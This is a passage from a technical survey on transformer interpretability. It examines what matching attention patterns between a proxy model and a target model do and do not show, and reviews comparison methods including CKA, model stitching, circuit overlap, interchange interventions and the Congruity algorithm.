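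The attention pattern also leaves out the length of $f(x_j)$, the vector that each weight $A_{ij}$ multiplies. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured these lengths in BERT, a 2018 Google model in which each position can attend to the text on both sides. Within a head, the standard deviation of the lengths was on average 22 per cent of their mean. In the most variable head, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest. They therefore propose *norm-weighted attention*, which replaces $A_{ij}$ with $\lVert A_{ij} f(x_j)\rVert$, the length of the vector that position $j$ contributes to the sum.

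BERT's input format puts a separator token after each passage, and many heads give it a lot of weight. Earlier researchers had found that changing this weight hardly affected the model's predictions. Norm-weighted attention explains why. The more weight a head puts on a separator, the shorter the transformed vector there tends to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the separator's contribution stays small. BERT also discounts common words through the value path. Rarer words had longer transformed vectors, with a correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and length, but attention weights had almost no relation to frequency (0.06). A proxy could reproduce BERT's attention patterns and still lack this discounting.

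Two heads can look more alike than they are when both attend mostly to a token that contributes little to their outputs. For example, one head might have weights (0.9, 0.1, 0) and another (0.9, 0, 0.1), where the first position holds a separator and the other two hold words. The two patterns have a cosine similarity of 0.99. But if the transformed vector has length 0.1 at the separator and 5 at each word, the separator contributes a vector of length 0.09 to each head's output, while a different word in each head contributes one of length 0.5. Norm-weighted attention would reveal this difference. It would not distinguish the two heads that raise and lower the logit of "cat", because a vector and its opposite have the same length.

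### What the source vector already holds

When a head attends to "cat", it reads the vector at the position of "cat", to which earlier layers have added much information from other tokens. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients to estimate how strongly each input token influenced each of BERT's intermediate vectors. The token at a vector's own position accounted for a median of 30.6 per cent of the influence after the first layer, 14.4 per cent after the sixth and 10.7 per cent after the twelfth and last. In the last two layers, 30 per cent of the vectors were influenced more by some other token than by the token at their own position.

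The original token is still easy to identify. The researchers recovered 93 per cent of tokens from the last layer's vectors by applying a linear map and finding the nearest input token in the sentence. So a late head that attends to "cat" could be retrieving the identity of the word, information about the rest of the sentence, or both.

By contrast, a late head whose values come only from a frozen token stream can fetch only the embedding of "cat", even if its attention pattern is identical. (BERT's percentages need not hold for decoder-only models, where early positions have little other text to absorb.)

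The gap widens when researchers trace attention through several layers. With patterns held fixed, the contribution that travels from position $k$ to position $j$ in one layer and on to position $i$ in the next is

$$A^{(2)}_{ij}\,A^{(1)}_{jk}\;V_2V_1\,x_k,$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the value paths of the two heads. If both weights are 0.9, their product is 0.81, which looks like a strong route from $k$ to $i$. But the matrix product $V_2V_1$ may be close to zero, if the second head ignores the directions in which the first one writes. Models without value composition lack the term altogether. Two models could agree on every attention weight in both layers, and information might still take this route in only one of them.

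### Different weights, same output

Heads can also have different attention patterns but the same output. Suppose a head reads from two positions whose transformed vectors are both (2, 1). With weights of (0.9, 0.1), its output is 0.9 × (2, 1) + 0.1 × (2, 1) = (2, 1), and weights of (0.1, 0.9) give the same result. The original vectors can differ as long as the transformed ones are equal. In the toy model's run on "the cat sat", the vectors at "the" and "cat" were (1, 0) and (1, 2), but the head's value for each was 1, so swapping its weights on those two words would leave its output at 1.24.

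Brunner and colleagues prove that such freedom is normal in long texts. Suppose a head reads from $n$ positions and its values have $d_v$ dimensions. A change $\delta$ in the weights goes unnoticed by the rest of the model if

$$\sum_{j} \delta_j f(x_j) = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_j \delta_j = 0.$$

Any change to a query's $n$ attention weights must keep the head's output the same and the weights summing to 1. The value vectors span at most $d_v$ dimensions, so these two conditions give at most $d_v + 1$ equations in $n$ unknowns. This leaves at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions in which the weights can change. Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive.

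The toy head has three positions and one-dimensional values, which leaves 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 direction in which the attention weights can change without changing the output. That direction moves weight between "the" and "cat", so any weights of the form $(t,\ 0.76 - t,\ 0.24)$ give the output 1.24. A head with 64-dimensional values that reads from 1,000 positions has at least 935 such directions. The weights can change much less this way when a head puts nearly all its weight on one position, because the other weights can't fall below zero.

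To remove this ambiguity, Brunner and colleagues subtract the part of the weights that the value path cancels, and call the remainder *effective attention*. In BERT, effective and ordinary attention were identical on texts shorter than 64 tokens (the dimension of its value vectors), and their correlation fell as texts grew longer. Effective attention also lacked the peak on separators in the middle layers, in line with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding. Effective attention can be negative, which makes it harder to interpret as weights. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a variant whose weights stay positive and sum to 1.

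The proof treats the weights as free numbers, but a head has to compute them from its queries and keys. The size of the key vectors therefore matters too, according to *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021). Many of the 935 directions may lead to patterns that no setting of a real head's parameters would produce across a range of texts. Under the theorem, a difference between two patterns does not prove a difference in output. Experiments are needed to find out whether patterns in trained models differ in ways that leave the output unchanged.

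### Parsing brackets with uniform attention

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied strings of nested brackets of several types. After "( [ ]", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is ")". An obvious way to find it is to attend to the most recent bracket that is still open, and earlier researchers had found heads that seemed to do this.

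Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can solve the task with *uniform* attention, which gives every earlier position the same weight. The first layer labels each bracket with its type and depth. The second layer's value path then gives the two brackets of a matched pair opposite vectors. In "( [ ]", the three vectors might be $a$, $b$ and $-b$, whose average is $a/3$. Only the open round bracket is left, and a feed-forward network can read off which bracket should close it. (The construction also needs a starting token, and a feed-forward part six layers deep.)

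In this model, the value path and the feed-forward network do all the parsing. The attention pattern is the same for every string of a given length, and a model that averages its input for an unrelated purpose would have the same pattern. Two models could therefore have identical attention patterns even if only one of them can match brackets. Comparing any single weight matrix would be no more reliable, since Wen and colleagues also prove that two transformers with different functions can share one.

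If the first layer passes on only type and depth, a model that predicts optimally at every length must still satisfy a *balance condition*, under which each matched pair cancels out in the attention output. Near-optimal models trained on strings of length $N$ may leave a small remainder, which must shrink in proportion to $1/N$. Many attention patterns satisfy the condition, including many with no visible relation to the nesting.

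Trained models varied widely in their attention patterns. The researchers trained small two-layer transformers from 40 random starting points and compared their second-layer patterns on a string of 16 brackets. The average squared difference between two models was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 between random patterns. All the models chose the right closing bracket at least 97 per cent of the time. On this task, a proxy's pattern may differ from the target's no more than the pattern of a second copy of the target trained from another starting point would.

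When the researchers fixed the first layer so that it passed on only type and depth, the average difference between seeds fell to 0.24. Restricting what the head could read removed most of the variation. A separated architecture also restricts what its heads read, so its seeds might agree closely with one another, but their shared pattern could still differ from the target's.

The patterns were not fully interchangeable, either. Models that came closer to the balance condition were more accurate on strings about 16 times as long as those in training, and training them to satisfy the condition improved their accuracy further. Measuring balance requires the values as well as the attention weights.

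### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued in 2019 about the related question of whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. The models in that dispute were mostly recurrent networks. These read a text word by word in both directions, then average the resulting vectors with a single attention layer.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, looked for different attention weights that would leave a model's prediction unchanged. For one negative film review, the trained network put most of its attention on the word "waste". They found weights that put it on "was" instead, and the predicted probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01. Across their text classification tasks, they often found very different weights that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. One exception was detecting diabetes in hospital notes, where a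 few words strongly indicate the diagnosis. When the model had predicted diabetes, changing the weights usually changed the prediction.

On the classification tasks, the average correlation between word rankings by attention and by a gradient-based measure of importance was between 0.08 and 0.47. In a simpler model, where each position held information about its own word only, it was between 0.65 and 0.81. Attention to the frozen token stream in a separated architecture may therefore be a better guide to which words matter than attention in a standard transformer. So even if the patterns match, an interpretation that is right for the proxy could be wrong for the standard transformer.

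Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, cut off from the part of the network that computes them. No single model had produced all those alternative patterns. They also argued that one explanation doesn't become false because another exists. Their own experiments gave a more mixed picture:

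- On two news classification tasks, forcing uniform attention lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) by less than 0.01. Attention could hardly explain predictions that did not need it.
- They trained whole models to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. This worked on four datasets, but the patterns were less extreme than those that Jain and Wallace had found.
- They froze a trained network's attention weights and used them to guide a simple model that saw each word without its context. On the diabetes task, this model scored 0.75, compared with 0.70 when it learned its own weights and 0.40 with uniform weights. Weights from the model trained to attend differently gave only 0.50.

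The last experiment shows that the trained weights held information about the task that a different model could use. But on a second medical task, the alternative weights worked as well as the original ones. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reported that the same training method did not produce different attention on question answering or on judging whether one sentence follows from another. So attention can vary more freely on some tasks than on others.

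Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount how the dispute helped move the field from looking at patterns to intervening on heads. They review evidence that the heads with the highest attention weights were not necessarily the ones whose removal did the most damage.

Interventions can also show what a head takes from the position it attends to. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained ten-layer transformers to find one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$, with a third input, $D$, specifying which digit. The answer is $\lfloor N/B^D\rfloor \bmod B$, and the models were right 99.83 per cent of the time on new combinations of number and base. A linear readout at the position of $D$ recovered the quotient $N/B^D$ with $R^2$ = 0.96. The positions that produce the answer read from the position of $D$, so they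 could be taking the quotient from it, but the readout alone does not show that they do.

Darade and Thorat tested this with interchange interventions. They replaced the keys and values that the answer positions read at $D$ with those from another prompt. If the other prompt differed only in $N$ or only in $B$, the answer never changed, although the quotient did. If it differed only in $D$, the model gave the other prompt's answer 99.84 per cent of the time. The answer positions were using this route to learn which digit to report. A second search suggested that $N$, $B$ and $D$ mostly reach the answer positions by separate routes, and that the model combines them there. (Because the researchers replaced keys and values together, the experiment does not separate a change in where the heads read from a change in what they moved.)

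In another test, accuracy stayed at 99.75 per cent when the answer positions could not read at $D$ in the last six layers. Whether a proxy matches this part of the attention pattern in those layers could therefore be very weak evidence of whether it captures how the target solves the task.

### What a match rules out

Matching attention patterns support some firm conclusions, especially about positions with very little weight. If two heads both give a position a weight of 0.001, and transformed vectors are at most 5 units long, neither head adds more than 0.005 units from that position, even if the two heads transform vectors differently. This limit covers only what the heads read directly from that position, because another head may have copied the information earlier to a position that they do read.

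A match across every head and layer would show more than a partial match. Attention is the only way for information to move between positions in a transformer, so two models with the same patterns have the same possible routes, and neither can send much information along a route where the attention weights are close to zero. The value paths determine which of the remaining routes carry information.

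A mismatch in attention patterns is informative when only one position contains the information needed for the prediction. Suppose an induction head in the target is copying a token that occurs only once in the preceding text. A head in the proxy that puts almost no weight on that token can't be copying it directly, so it does not perform the same function on this input. The same mismatch would mean less on ordinary text, where several positions may contain the same information. The mismatch should also be larger than the one in the seed baseline.

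Two heads can also attend to the same token in some inputs while following different rules. In "the cat sat", a head that always attends to the previous position and a head that attends from verbs to their subjects both attend from "sat" to "cat". In "the cat on the mat sat", the first attends from "sat" to "mat" and the second to "cat". Agreement across inputs that vary words and positions separately is therefore much better evidence that two heads follow the same rule.

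### Training a new model from another model's patterns

Wiegreffe and Pinter's frozen attention weights helped a simple model. Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, tried something similar with full-sized image transformers, which treat small patches of a picture as tokens. Their "teacher" had learned to fill in hidden patches. The "student" had the same architecture but started with random weights and was trained to classify pictures.

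In *attention copy*, the student uses the teacher's attention patterns for each picture and learns everything else itself. In *attention distillation*, it computes its own patterns and training pushes them towards the teacher's. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, was as follows:

| How the classifier was made | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Copying the patterns of an untrained teacher | 72.7 |
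| Training from scratch | 83.0 |
| Copying the trained teacher's patterns | 85.1 |
| Distilling the trained teacher's patterns | 85.7 |
| Starting from all the teacher's weights | 85.7 |

Copying the teacher's attention patterns alone gave 78 per cent of the benefit of starting from all its weights, and distilling them gave all of it. Patterns from an untrained teacher hurt performance, so the benefit came from what the teacher had learned about which patches belong together. This is the best reason to take a match seriously, since two models that arrive at similar patterns independently have probably learned some of the same things about their inputs.

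Li and colleagues also compared the students' internal representations with those of the teacher after it had been trained to classify. By a standard similarity score, the students' representations were no closer to the teacher's than those of a model trained from scratch. Averaging the predictions of the distilled student and the retrained teacher raised accuracy to 86.3 per cent, a sign that the two made partly different mistakes. The teacher's attention patterns may have changed during that training, so this is not quite a comparison of models with identical patterns. The results still suggest that models with closely matching attention patterns can learn different features.

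Copying attention helped less when the teacher had trained on different pictures. On a collection of plant and animal photographs, copying attention raised accuracy from 49.7 to 69.1 per cent, whereas starting from the teacher's weights raised it to 75.9 per cent.

Architecture matters too. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, repeated the experiment with 20 teachers from 11 families of models. Attention patterns from seven families helped the student, by up to 13.9 percentage points. Those from the other four left it up to 5.1 points worse off than training from scratch. All four families had some component that the standard student lacked, such as LayerScale, a set of learned factors that rescale each layer's output.

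Qin and colleagues then added the missing components to the student, with random starting weights. For one teacher, this turned a 3.2-point loss from copying into a 13.7-point gain. Another teacher had two such components. Adding either one alone still left the student worse than one trained from scratch, but adding both produced a 17.9-point gain. Without a teacher, students with the added components did 2 to 3 points worse than standard ones, so the components alone did not produce the gains.

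It is less clear that these students failed despite having matching patterns. In the distillation experiments, the standard students matched the teacher almost perfectly in the early layers but diverged sharply in the last three. The paper defines copying as transferring the teacher's attention weight matrices, whereas Li and colleagues copied the patterns themselves. The same matrices produce different patterns when applied to different vectors. But the paper also says that the copied patterns are the teacher's own, so it is unclear whether the student received the matrices or the patterns.

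A modest difference in architecture, LayerScale, was enough to make transferred attention patterns harmful instead of helpful. Separate streams change the computation around attention more than LayerScale does, so a standard transformer's patterns may be of little use to a model with separate streams. Researchers could test this by giving a late-fusion student the patterns of a standard teacher. If the student did well, its more limited value path would be enough to make use of those patterns. If it did badly, matching patterns in the two architectures would be weaker evidence that they use the same method.

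### Which conclusions a match supports

The table applies when a head in the proxy and a head in the target have closely matching attention patterns on a stated set of inputs.

| Conclusion | Support from the match | Reason, or further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither head reads much directly from positions with almost no weight | Sufficient alone | Holds for transformed vectors of ordinary length |
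| The two heads are worth testing as counterparts | Sufficient alone | This is only a hypothesis about their function |
| The heads choose positions by the same rule | Sufficient with added evidence | The match persists when words and positions vary separately |
| The models have learned similar things about which positions matter | Sufficient with added evidence | The match is closer than with untrained models and does not come from separators or uniform attention |
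| The heads move the same information | Sufficient with added evidence | Swapping the values they read has the same effect in both models |
| The heads matter equally for a behaviour | Sufficient with added evidence | Ablating each head does similar damage |
| The models have the same internal representations | Not supported | Students trained on a teacher's patterns learned different features |
| Later layers process the result in the same way | Not supported | Uniform attention can serve a bracket parser or an unrelated task |
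| The models use the same circuit | Not supported | The value paths, the connections between heads and the feed-forward layers can all differ |
| A mechanism missing from the proxy is also missing from the target | Not supported | The target may send information along a route that the proxy's architecture closes |

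## Methods for comparing the internals of two models

Showing that two models have similar attention patterns does not test most claims about their internals. Other measurements can test those claims, but each can also give a high score to models that work differently.

| Method | Detects | Misses | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output divergence | Different predictions | Different routes to the same prediction | A shared vocabulary |
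| Similarity of attention patterns | Heads that read from different places | What the heads move | The same tokens, and a way to pair heads |
| Centred kernel alignment | Differences in the overall geometry of hidden vectors | Small directions that matter for behaviour | Many more examples than dimensions |
| Linear maps | Information that only one model holds | Whether either model uses it | Separate examples for fitting and scoring |
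| Model stitching | Vectors that the other model's later layers can't use | What the connecting layer learned by itself | Two editable models and some training |
| Circuit overlap | Different components or connections | The same algorithm in other components | Components that correspond |
| Interchange interventions | Internal values with different effects | Mechanisms nobody thought to test | A hypothesis, and a place to test it in each model |

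### Outputs

Let $P$ and $Q$ be the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token $v$. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ between two models' next-token distributions $P$ and $Q$ is zero when the distributions are identical and grows when tokens that are likely under $P$ are unlikely under $Q$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$. It equals $\tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,M)$, is symmetric in $P$ and $Q$, and never exceeds one bit.

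Both measures detect differences that comparing only the top predictions would miss. With its head ablated, the toy model still predicts "on" after "the cat sat", but the probability falls from 81 to 64 per cent. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the intact and ablated models is 0.12 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

### How shared structure inflates attention scores

The cosine similarity of two attention patterns is their dot product divided by the product of their norms. For the patterns (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2, 0), it is 0.985. Almost all of this similarity comes from the first token, where both heads put most of their weight. If we drop the first token and renormalise the patterns to sum to 1, they become (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0), and their cosine similarity falls to 0.707.

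Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same problem. When two heads put the same weight $w$ on one token, the divergence between the full patterns is $1-w$ times the divergence between the renormalised remainders. In the example, the divergence is 0.06 bits when the first token is included and 0.31 bits when it is left out.

This situation is common in language models, where many heads put a lot of weight on the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an *attention sink*. If a head puts 0.99 of its weight on the sink, dropping the sink and renormalising leaves a score that describes only one per cent of the head's attention. It is therefore best to report both scores, along with the weight removed.

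Short texts inflate scores too. In a decoder-only model, the first position can attend only to itself and the second has two choices, so all heads have similar patterns near the start. Suppose one head spreads its attention evenly and another always picks a single position. Over a text of $T$ tokens, the cosine between their full tables is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1T}{T}},$$

which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, found that the similarity between heads in different seeds of a model fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens, but this arithmetic probably contributed.

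### Matching heads

The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so researchers have to decide which heads to compare. Bali and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. They run two models on the same prompts and compute the cosine between the attention tables of every pair of heads in the same layer.
2. They average each pair's scores over the prompts.
3. For each head in the first model, they keep the score of the best-matching head in the second.
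4. They repeat this with every other seed and average the results.

This procedure can match several proxy heads to the same target head. If a proxy had eight previous-token heads and the target had one, all eight would score close to 1, even if the target's other heads had no counterpart in the proxy. Scoring the target's heads against the proxy's as well would reveal the missing counterparts.

Restricting the search to one layer also suits two seeds of one architecture better than two different architectures, which may have similar heads at different depths, as Kerce and Fox's models did with position-dependent heads. Bali and colleagues also tried searching all layers, which raised the scores slightly because each head had more candidates.

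Picking the best of many candidates raises the score even when none is a real counterpart. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, analyse this effect for searches over pairs of layers. If chance scores have mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the best of $M$ exceeds $\mu$ on average by at most a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$. For example, if the scores of unrelated heads follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, the best of 12 averages 0.66 and the best of 100 averages 0.75.

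Bali and colleagues use the same prompts to choose the match and to score it. If researchers instead match heads on one set of texts and score them on another, a lucky resemblance on particular texts no longer counts. Two heads that resemble each other everywhere for a trivial reason would still score highly, so an attention score needs further baselines:

- The *seed baseline* comes from running the same procedure on two seeds of the target's architecture.
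- *Shuffled patterns* pair one head's pattern on a text with the other head's pattern on a different text of the same length. Attention sinks and preferences for nearby tokens survive the shuffle, but dependence on the particular words does not. Gröger and colleagues recommend repeating the whole search on shuffled data, so that the baseline includes the gain from picking the best match.
- *Simple patterns* replace one of the heads with a fixed rule, such as "attend to the previous token", or with average weights for each distance or each pair of words.

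*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) measures each head's average attention from one word to another. These averages correlate strongly with how often the words occur together. Replacing every head in three Pythia models with its averages did not change the loss early in training, but raised it later. Two models early in training could therefore have very similar attention patterns just because they had learned from the same word statistics. A stricter comparison would subtract the averages from each head's pattern and compare what is left.

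### Hidden vectors

Let $X$ and $Y$ hold two models' hidden vectors for the same $n$ tokens, with one row per token and the mean of each column subtracted. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed comparing them by *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). Its linear form is

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

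where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when tokens with similar vectors in one model also have similar vectors in the other. It stays the same if one rotates either model's coordinates or rescales them all equally.

The alternative is to fit the best linear map $B$ from one model to the other and report the share of variance it explains:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\min_B\lVert X-YB\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}.$$

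Stretching one of $Y$'s coordinates changes CKA but not $R^2$. If $X$ has two uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, and $Y$ is a copy with the second coordinate ten times as large, $R^2$ is 1 in both directions and CKA is 0.71. In a separated architecture such as the disentangled transformer, a known matrix converts the model's vector into the original residual stream. $R^2$ in that direction is therefore exactly 1, but CKA can be much lower, so a low CKA score does not prove that a proxy is unfaithful.

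A high CKA or $R^2$ can also mislead, because both mostly reflect the largest directions of variation. Suppose two models share a coordinate with a standard deviation of 10, and each also has an unrelated coordinate with a standard deviation of 1. CKA is then 0.9999 and $R^2$ is 0.99, but a behaviour that depends on the small coordinate could work differently in each model.

The result also depends on which tokens are compared. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares three language models before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. CKA between the two versions was 0.97 to 0.999 on the words of a text, but 0.44 to 0.99 at the position where the model forms its answer, with medians of 0.65 to 0.85. An average over all positions could easily have hidden this difference.

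A linear map from vectors with 768 coordinates can usually reproduce any set of values at 768 or fewer tokens, so researchers must compute $R^2$ on tokens they did not use for fitting. CKA avoids this problem, but its chance level is above zero. Gröger and colleagues show that this level rises with the ratio of dimensions to examples. For two unrelated sets of random vectors with 768 equally strong dimensions, the chance level is about 0.43 on 1,000 tokens. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) links the chance level to the number of directions in which the vectors vary rather than their nominal width. Shuffling the rows of $Y$ and recomputing CKA gives the right chance level in either case.

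A measure based on nearest neighbours is less sensitive to width. It is the fraction of a token's $k$ nearest neighbours that are the same in both models. For $n$ tokens, its chance level is $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,000 tokens. When Gröger and colleagues corrected earlier comparisons of vision and language models for chance, the agreement on neighbours remained, but the evidence from CKA that models become more alike as they get larger largely disappeared.

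Architecture alone can affect similarity scores. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), recurrent networks trained on the same task clustered by architecture when compared using CKA. A low score between a separated model and a standard one might therefore reflect their different architectures more than differences in how they solve the task.

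### Model stitching

*Model stitching* tests whether the later layers of one model can work with the vectors of another. Researchers run model $f$ up to layer $i$, pass the result through a small connecting layer $T$, and let model $g$ finish the computation from layer $j$:

$$h(x) = g_{>j}\big(T(f_{\le i}(x))\big).$$

Model stitching feeds one model's vectors into another model, $g$, through a map $T$. Researchers freeze both models and train only $T$, either to reproduce $g$'s own vectors at layer $j$ or to do well on the task. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) calls two models stitchable if the combined model is about as accurate as $g$.

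A connecting layer trained on the task may learn part of the task itself. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests measuring how much it learns by stitching from a network with random weights. The stitching test can also be too easy to pass. *Model Stitching* (2023), a study of image networks, found that stitching worked between many layers that were not neighbours, although only neighbouring layers were expected to be interchangeable.

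Most early stitching studies joined networks of the same architecture, and according to *NinaXander* (2026), stitching across architectures remained an open problem. Stitching results are harder to interpret for late-fusion models because their upper layers also read the frozen token stream, and may do fairly well from that alone if researchers supply the correct one. A suitable baseline would keep the token stream and take the context stream from a network with random weights.

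### Circuit overlap

The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. Computing it requires knowing which components in one model correspond to which in the other. If a method matches 80 per cent of heads correctly, it matches both ends of a connection correctly about 64 per cent of the time, so two identical circuits would score only about 0.47 (0.64/1.36).

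Researchers can find very different circuits when they analyse the same model twice. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for GPT-2 small's circuit for the "John and Mary" task using thousands of combinations of published settings. The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.04. The two most common conclusions were that the behaviour was mainly in the early layers and that it was mainly in the late layers. The mean index of 0.14 was still about 45 times the chance level for circuits of typical size. Low overlap between a proxy's circuit and its target's is therefore weak evidence that the models differ, unless researchers use the same settings for both and know how much the results vary within each model.

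### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention can test whether an internal value has the same effect in two models. Take a hypothesis from the proxy, for example that a certain value records which quotation mark opened a string:

1. Find the place where each model is supposed to store this value.
2. Run both models on a string that opens with a double mark, and on another that opens with a single mark.
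3. Run them on the first string again, but insert the stored value from the second.
4. Check whether both models now close the string with a single mark.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of interchange interventions in which a model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts. It is the most direct evidence of a shared mechanism, but its strength depends on how freely researchers may search for the stored value. Sun and Toneva cite a proof that nearly any network can be said to implement nearly any algorithm if any mapping between the two is allowed. Researchers should therefore use only simple mappings and test them on new inputs.

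The result also depends on which values replace the neurons' original ones. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, set 12 neurons in a small Qwen model to zero while the model answered questions about capital cities. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from other capital-city questions also had almost no effect, because those values were nearly the same for every question. The answers depended on these neurons, but Yavuz found no sign that they carried information about a particular city. A proxy and a target could therefore both pass the zeroing test without sharing anything specific to the question.

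### One behaviour, several explanations

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) shows that the standard tests do not guarantee that each behaviour in a network has one correct explanation. All these comparisons would be simpler if it did. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to list every circuit in it.

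Eighty-five circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each of their neurons as logic gates. For each of two different XOR algorithms, there were also neurons that responded to interchange interventions exactly as the algorithm predicts. Across the two algorithms, there were 159 such ways to match the algorithm to neurons.

More than one algorithm may fit the same model, which weakens both evidence that a proxy matches its target and evidence that it differs. If researchers find algorithm A in both models, a second algorithm might still fit only one of them. If they find A in the proxy and B in the target, both algorithms might fit both models.

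These counts probably overstate the problem. A circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a separate circuit, so many of the 85 circuits may be nearly the same. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so it is a weak test. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, though there was no clear further drop beyond four gates. But the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

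Yavuz found something similar in pretrained language models. Each question had two steps. For example, one about *The Lion King* had Simba as its intermediate step and Scar as its answer. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a question about the intermediate step alone, and the models usually switched to the intermediate answer. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Among the questions where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it in 3 of 10 questions for a Qwen model, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. This was less common when the model had been confident of its original answer.

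Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. That is reasonable for a researcher who wants to know what an ablation will do, but it doesn't help someone who wants to show that a mechanism is absent, because another valid explanation might include it. Another reply is to tighten the tests, for example by requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out. Preferring the smallest circuit is not enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject a quite different explanation because it has one more neuron.

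### Interpretive equivalence and Congruity

Sun and Toneva reply by comparing sets of networks instead of single explanations. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their algorithm, *Congruity*, estimates whether two models share an interpretation without anyone having to work out what it is:

1. In each model, find components that make no difference to the task.
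2. Alter those components in various ways to produce variants of each model. The variants should still solve the task by the original mechanism.
3. Take two variants of the first model and one of the second, and record their hidden vectors on the same inputs.
4. Count 1 if the first variant is at least as close to its sibling as to the other model's variant, and 0 otherwise. The distance is the error of the best linear map between the two sets of vectors, in whichever direction is worse. The map may not stretch the vectors.
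5. Swap the two models' roles and count again.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 $n$ times, add up the counts to get $s$, and compute $1-\lvert s/n-1\rvert$.

With $n=10$ there are 20 comparisons. If siblings are closer in all 20, $s$ is 20 and the score is 0, so the models differ. If siblings are closer in only 10, the score is 1, and a variant's vectors can't be used to tell which model it came from. If $s$ is 13, the score is 0.7.

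Sun and Toneva first tested the algorithm on 600 transformers built from their six hand-written programs, 100 for each. The transformers had 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 heads per layer and widths from 32 to 2,048. Transformers that ran the same program had high scores. The four sorting programs averaged 0.43 when compared with one another and 0.01 when compared with the duplicate-checking programs. The algorithm separated the two basic methods even though the transformers differed greatly in size.

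Their second test used the "John and Mary" task. They made ten variants of each of several GPT-2 and Pythia models by replacing the outputs of heads outside the known circuits with outputs from a sentence with the names swapped. On 200 sentences, the average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, and the average between families was 0.13. This fits earlier findings that each family has its own circuit.

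But the families also differ in architecture and training data, which might lower the score even if two models shared a mechanism. The first test partly addresses this concern because its transformers varied in size, but they were all of the same general kind. A stronger check would use a task that GPT-2 and Pythia solve with the same circuit. Intermediate scores are also hard to interpret. For example, Sun and Toneva got a score of 0.48 when they compared GPT-2's ordinary next-token prediction with its labelling of parts of speech, although the two tasks are quite different.

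Their mathematical results rest on four assumptions:

- A small change in a circuit causes only a proportionate change in the hidden vectors.
- The two models' outputs differ by at most a fixed amount, $\Delta$, on the task.
- The distance between two implementations depends on a fixed set of observable components.
- The hidden vectors reveal those components up to a small error, $\omega$.

Under these assumptions, the distance between two interpretations is at most

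$$\kappa_1+\kappa_2+d_{\text{repr}}+2\omega+\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta.$$

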